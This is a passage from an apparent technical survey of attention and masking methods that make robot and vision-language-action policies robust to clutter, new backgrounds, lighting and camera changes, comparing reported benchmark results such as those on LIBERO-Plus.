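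Even so, Ye and colleagues found that agents in one game could still tell left from right in the cropped and rotated view, which should have been impossible. The key and the door were always on the left in training and on the right in the test, and the agents still went left and rarely won. They had learned to work out the original direction from the rotated pixels of the character, which no crop around the character could remove. Replacing the character with a plain square improved the results in every experiment.

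## Robots and large pretrained models under clutter and new backgrounds

Outside games and simulated control, most recent tests of selective attention use robots that learn by imitating demonstrated actions. MaDi's robot arm and the DeGuV policies learned by reinforcement, but nearly all the robots in this section learned by imitation. The main exception is RIPT-VLA, a large model whose developers added a stage of reinforcement learning.

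A demonstration supplies the right action at every step, so it is a stronger training signal for a selector than a reward at the end of an episode. Although the robot results therefore can't show that reward would have trained the same selectors, they do show what happens when a trained selector receives an unfamiliar image. Policies trained from demonstrations and policies trained from reward both face this problem.

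### Clutter around the target

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-DP3*, study clutter with DP3, a policy that acts from a point cloud (the 3D positions of points on visible surfaces). Their method uses a detector and a segmentation model to outline the target named in a text prompt. It then projects each 3D point onto the image and gives it three numbers, which encode whether it belongs to the target, how deep inside the outline it lies, and whether it belongs to the background. A point in the middle of the target gets (1, 1, 0), one near the edge might get (1, 0.2, 0), and one on a distractor gets (0, 0, 1). The policy receives a summary of these numbers along with the unfiltered point cloud.

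The policies learned each task from ten demonstrations. Yan and colleagues then added more and more unfamiliar objects to three cube-moving tasks on a real arm:

| Policy | Original scene | With clips | With sticks too | With further objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP3 | 52% | 43% | 38% | 13% |
| Attention-DP3 | 73% | 72% | 65% | 45% |

In the most cluttered scenes, Attention-DP3 kept 62% of its original success rate and DP3 kept 25%.

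Incorrect segmentation did not visibly harm Attention-DP3's performance compared with DP3. In another test, the segmentation was correct in 366 of 500 trials. In those trials, Attention-DP3 succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 42% for DP3 from the same starting positions. In the other 134 trials, both succeeded about 22% of the time. Attention-DP3 could still use the whole point cloud when the segmentation was wrong.

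It is less clear why the labels help. According to the method's formulas, the network that summarises them doesn't receive the points' coordinates, so the summary can reflect how much of the target is visible but not where it is. With random dropout of the mask at a rate of 90%, the success rate was still 46%, compared with 52% for the full mask and 37% for DP3. The way a policy receives the labels evidently matters a great deal, because the average over four tasks fell from 72% to 26% when Yan and colleagues instead attached them to the coordinates, which does show where the target is.

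Zhang, Memmel and colleagues (2025) remove the clutter in *PEEK*. They use a vision-language model, a large network pretrained on images and text, to mark the relevant points and draw the path that the gripper should follow. PEEK blacks out everything except a small square around each marked point, and the policy learns and acts from these edited images. To train the vision-language model, they tracked points in robot videos and labelled whatever moved, and the places where it ended up, as relevant. Including the destinations avoids StarWM's problem with targets that never move, but a stationary obstacle would still go unlabelled.

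On a real robot in new scenes, PEEK raised the overall success rate of ACT, a small policy, by a factor of 3.4 and that of π0, a large one, by a factor of 2.5. These figures are rough because each task had only five trials. In a simulated cube-stacking test of the method's two parts, a path and a mask, the policy succeeded 34% of the time with neither, 53% with the path alone, 66% with the mask alone and 74% with both.

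Mistakes do more harm when a mask removes parts of the image. ARRO, which builds its masks with a ready-made object detector, did not improve the overall success rate of either policy in the same real-robot tests. The detector often failed to find the right objects in clutter and almost always missed the gripper. *LENS* (2026) instead paints over the objects that a language model classifies as irrelevant.

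A robot can identify the right object and still fail to act on it correctly. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents w²VLA, which uses a frozen vision-language model to compute a heat map of the object named in the instruction. The policy receives this map together with general image features. With three to five distractors on a real table, the heat maps stayed sharp and the robot chose the right object. But its rate of successful contact fell from 100% to 67%, because it was less precise and sometimes closed its gripper in mid-air. The distractors may have affected the policy through the general features, which bypass the heat map.

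Keeping a fixed number of objects can also fail. In *SIR* (2026), policies act from a graph of the objects in the scene. With three to nine extra objects, the success rate fell by 3.3 points for an ordinary image policy and by 2.9 for a graph policy that keeps only the top-ranked objects. It hardly changed for graph policies that keep every object, or every object above a threshold. New objects may take up the limited places in the ranking. All these differences are small, however, because the image policy succeeded only about 15% of the time to begin with.

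Masking can help without a selector at test time. *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking* (2026) masks parts of a two-armed robot's input only during training, which makes the method closer to data augmentation. On the real robot, the success rate rose from 44% to 69% in clean scenes and from 12.5% to 61% with new distractors. In simulation, however, the method succeeded 63% of the time in clean scenes and only 15% in randomised ones.

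### New backgrounds and dim light

*Stereo Multistage Spatial Attention for Real-Time Mobile Manipulation Under Visual Scale Variation* (Cai, Ichiwara and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that resembles AttentionAgent. It picks six points in each of two camera images and passes only their coordinates, along with the robot's joint positions, to a recurrent network. Each point is a weighted average of positions, so the attention is soft. The second camera matters because it provides depth. When the policy received two copies of one camera's image, its success rate fell from 85% to 33%.

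The robot learned four household tasks, each from 54 demonstrations. Cai and colleagues then placed unfamiliar or moving objects near the target, halved the room's light, or put up a blue background board. They ran 30 trials per task in each altered condition and 50 in the original one. The averages over the four tasks are:

| Condition | ACT | ACT + attention points | Attention-point policy |
|---|---|---|---|
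| Original | 46% | 50% | 85% |
| Distractors | 13% | 37% | 86% |
| Half the light | 21% | 36% | 73% |
| Blue background | 6% | 30% | 58% |

Distractors had no measurable effect on the attention-point policy, but the new background did, and its effect varied greatly by task. Success at opening a microwave fell only from 98% to 93%, while success at taking a kettle fell from 92% to 43%. Cai and colleagues don't explain the kettle result. In their example images, the points stay on the relevant objects in every condition. But the policy gets only coordinates from the images, so even a small displacement might spoil a grasp.

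The middle column is the best evidence that the points themselves help. Adding them to ACT barely changed its success rate in the original scene but raised it in all three altered conditions. ACT still received features of the whole image, which Cai and colleagues consider the main reason it did worse than their own policy. In ViSaRL, adding a saliency map worked better than using it to filter the image, but that experiment measured how well agents learned a task. Filtering may deprive an agent of useful information during training but still make it less sensitive to a new background later.

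*TransMASK* uses the same mask for every image. The state s is a list of numbers for image features, object bounding boxes and the robot's own position, and the policy receives z = Ms, where M is a learned matrix. The weights in each row of M sum to 1, so giving more weight to one number leaves less for the others. As with Senapati and Hanna's fixed mask, an unfamiliar image can't change which numbers the mask selects, but it can change their values.

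In simulation, the policies were trained with a wooden table and tested with a marble one, differently coloured blocks, and a light that changed position, strength and colour in every episode. Every method's performance dropped by at least 45%, and TransMASK's success rate almost halved, though it still did better than the alternatives in nearly every comparison. The paper attributes the drop to small weights that remained on the image features. If a feature with a weight of 0.01 changes by 100, its weighted value still changes by 1.

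On a real robot, covering the table with a white sheet caused smaller performance losses. TransMASK clearly beat plain imitation in this test, but it was only slightly better than CLASS, a method that had trained with both tables. The size of TransMASK's overall advantage is uncertain, because the abstract reports an improvement of 30% or more in altered scenes, while the introduction reports about 9%.

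Strong light, like the sunset in CARLA, changes what a selector should keep. In *ActGaze* (2026), a robot with a learned gaze assembled LEGO bricks in 15 of 20 trials with clutter, compared with 13 for the baseline, but this difference could easily be chance. Under strong light, both succeeded in 11.

### Reinforcement learning that acts on attention

Reward normally affects a model's attention only through its output. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to train attention more directly in vision-language models that learn by reinforcement to answer questions about pictures. These models don't control robots.

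Yang and colleagues first estimated what share of a model's errors a better description of the image would correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning helped least on the benchmarks where this share was largest, so it seems to improve reasoning more than perception.

Their starting point is GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question, eight in this case, and reinforces those with above-average rewards. An answer's advantage A is positive if it did better than the group and negative if it did worse. An earlier method, OPAD, adds the term

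A · D(p, p_old)

Here p is the model's current distribution of attention over the picture, and p_old is the distribution it had when it produced the answer. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising this term keeps attention close to the pattern behind a good answer and pushes it away from the pattern behind a bad one. But an answer can be wrong because of faulty arithmetic even when the model attended to the right place.

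Their own method, GRAD, uses the best answer to the same question as the target:

loss = GRPO loss + λ · average of [max(−A, 0) · D(p, p_best)]

Only below-average answers add to the loss, and the worst ones add the most. Suppose the best answer put 80% of its attention on a fish's tail and 20% on its eye, and a weaker answer did the reverse. D is about 0.19. With an advantage of −1.5 and λ = 1, the paper's setting, this adds about 0.29 to the loss, and training moves attention towards the tail.

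| Average over seven benchmarks | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| GRPO + OPAD | 46.1 | 57.3 |
| GRPO + GRAD | 49.4 | 59.5 |

The choice of target matters. In a variant that also supervised attention to text, using a random answer as the target instead of the best one lowered the smaller model's average from 47.9 to 45.5, below plain GRPO's average. All these results come from a single random seed.

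The seven benchmarks are standard collections of questions about science, mathematics, counting and perception. They contain new pictures, but they don't test a model on the same picture with and without a new background or added distractors. The gains therefore show that supervising attention helps a model learn to answer questions, but not whether it makes the model more robust. GRAD also supervises attention only in the last layer, where the features at one position may already contain information about other parts of the picture.

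### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models on a simulated arm under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera, the robot's starting pose, instruction, light, background textures and image noise. The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks.

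The success rates of five of the ten models fell only slightly when unfamiliar objects appeared, but sharply when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target usually is. Clutter has little effect on a robot that heads for a memorised place, so robustness to clutter doesn't prove that a model selects the right object. On one group of tasks, one model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it still tended to carry out the original task.

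Reinforcement learning made no obvious difference. RIPT-VLA scored 68.4% over the whole benchmark, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, and the two had similar strengths and weaknesses.

*DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a soft selector to OpenVLA-OFT. The selector uses the instruction and the image to give each patch a relevance score between 0 and 1, then multiplies the patch's features by that score. Patches scoring below 0.3 are weakened again at every layer of the network. For example, a patch scoring 0.1 keeps 55% of its strength each time.

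Without any training on altered scenes, DIVA scored 72.6% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. It also scored higher on the original tasks, at 98.0% compared with 96.6%. If DIVA had kept the same share of its original score as OpenVLA-OFT did, it would have reached about 70.6% on LIBERO-Plus, so roughly two of the three points gained come from better transfer. On a real robot, DIVA completed more trials than OpenVLA-OFT with both new distractors and a new tabletop.

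The instruction was essential to the selector. On the original tasks, a version that judged relevance from the image alone scored 95.4%, while a comparable model without a selector scored 96.5%. Weakening too many patches also lowered the score, to 96.0%.

The next table compares success rates on LIBERO-Plus. The figures for π0.5, a large model trained on a lot of robot data, come from Tsagkas and colleagues, and those for ABot-M0 from *RoboSeed* (2026). The last row shows results for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues trained further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations.

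| Model | Original | Background | Light | Layout | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 93% | 89% | 74% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT + DIVA | 98% | 96% | 93% | 76% | 62% |
| w²VLA | 89% | 88% | 87% | 67% | 10% |
| ABot-M0 | 97% | 94% | 95% | 79% | 66% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 95% | 96% | 86% | 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied data | not reported | 94% | 95% | 78% | 93% |

The strong models lose only a few points on new backgrounds even without an added selector, so selection has little room to help. *StarVLA-α* (2026) attributes this kind of robustness to a strong pretrained vision-language model, which fits the view that robustness comes from better encoders. But the benchmark changes the textures of walls and tables, which is a milder change than playing a video behind the robot.

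A second camera on the robot's wrist also helps. Three of the models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials with the main camera's image blacked out. The wrist camera mostly shows what is near the gripper, so it works much like a crop around the player's character in a game.

### Moved cameras and unfamiliar targets

In these robot tests, selection works best against new objects near the target. It can also handle new backgrounds if the selector keeps finding the target. In the LIBERO-Plus tests of w²VLA, the simulator supplied the outlines of the relevant objects, so the selector could not make a mistake. New backgrounds and new lighting each lowered the policy's score by less than two points. The attention-point policy had to find the kettle itself, and a blue board halved its success rate.

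Even a perfect selector doesn't help when the camera moves. The success rate of w²VLA fell from 89% to 10% because the model had learned to map image positions to arm movements, and that mapping holds for only one camera position. If turning the camera shifts a cup from column 8 of the image grid to column 11, the heat map correctly marks column 11, but the arm reaches for the place that column 11 used to show. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using a depth camera to convert the heat map to 3D coordinates.

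Selection doesn't necessarily make moved cameras harder to handle, since DIVA gained most when the camera moved. But the varied demonstrations had a much larger effect, raising the success rate from 56% to 93%. They included the same kind of camera changes as the test, so this result doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of change missing from its training data. The *ΔWAM* model (2026) also had difficulty with moved cameras and new layouts, succeeding 61% and 58% of the time, compared with 94% for new backgrounds.

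When Tsagkas and colleagues replaced the vegetables in one task with unfamiliar objects, such as a soda can and a tube of toothpaste, w²VLA still chose the right object in most trials and always attempted the right action. Its completion rate fell by about 17 percentage points because the new shapes required movements that the demonstrations had not included.
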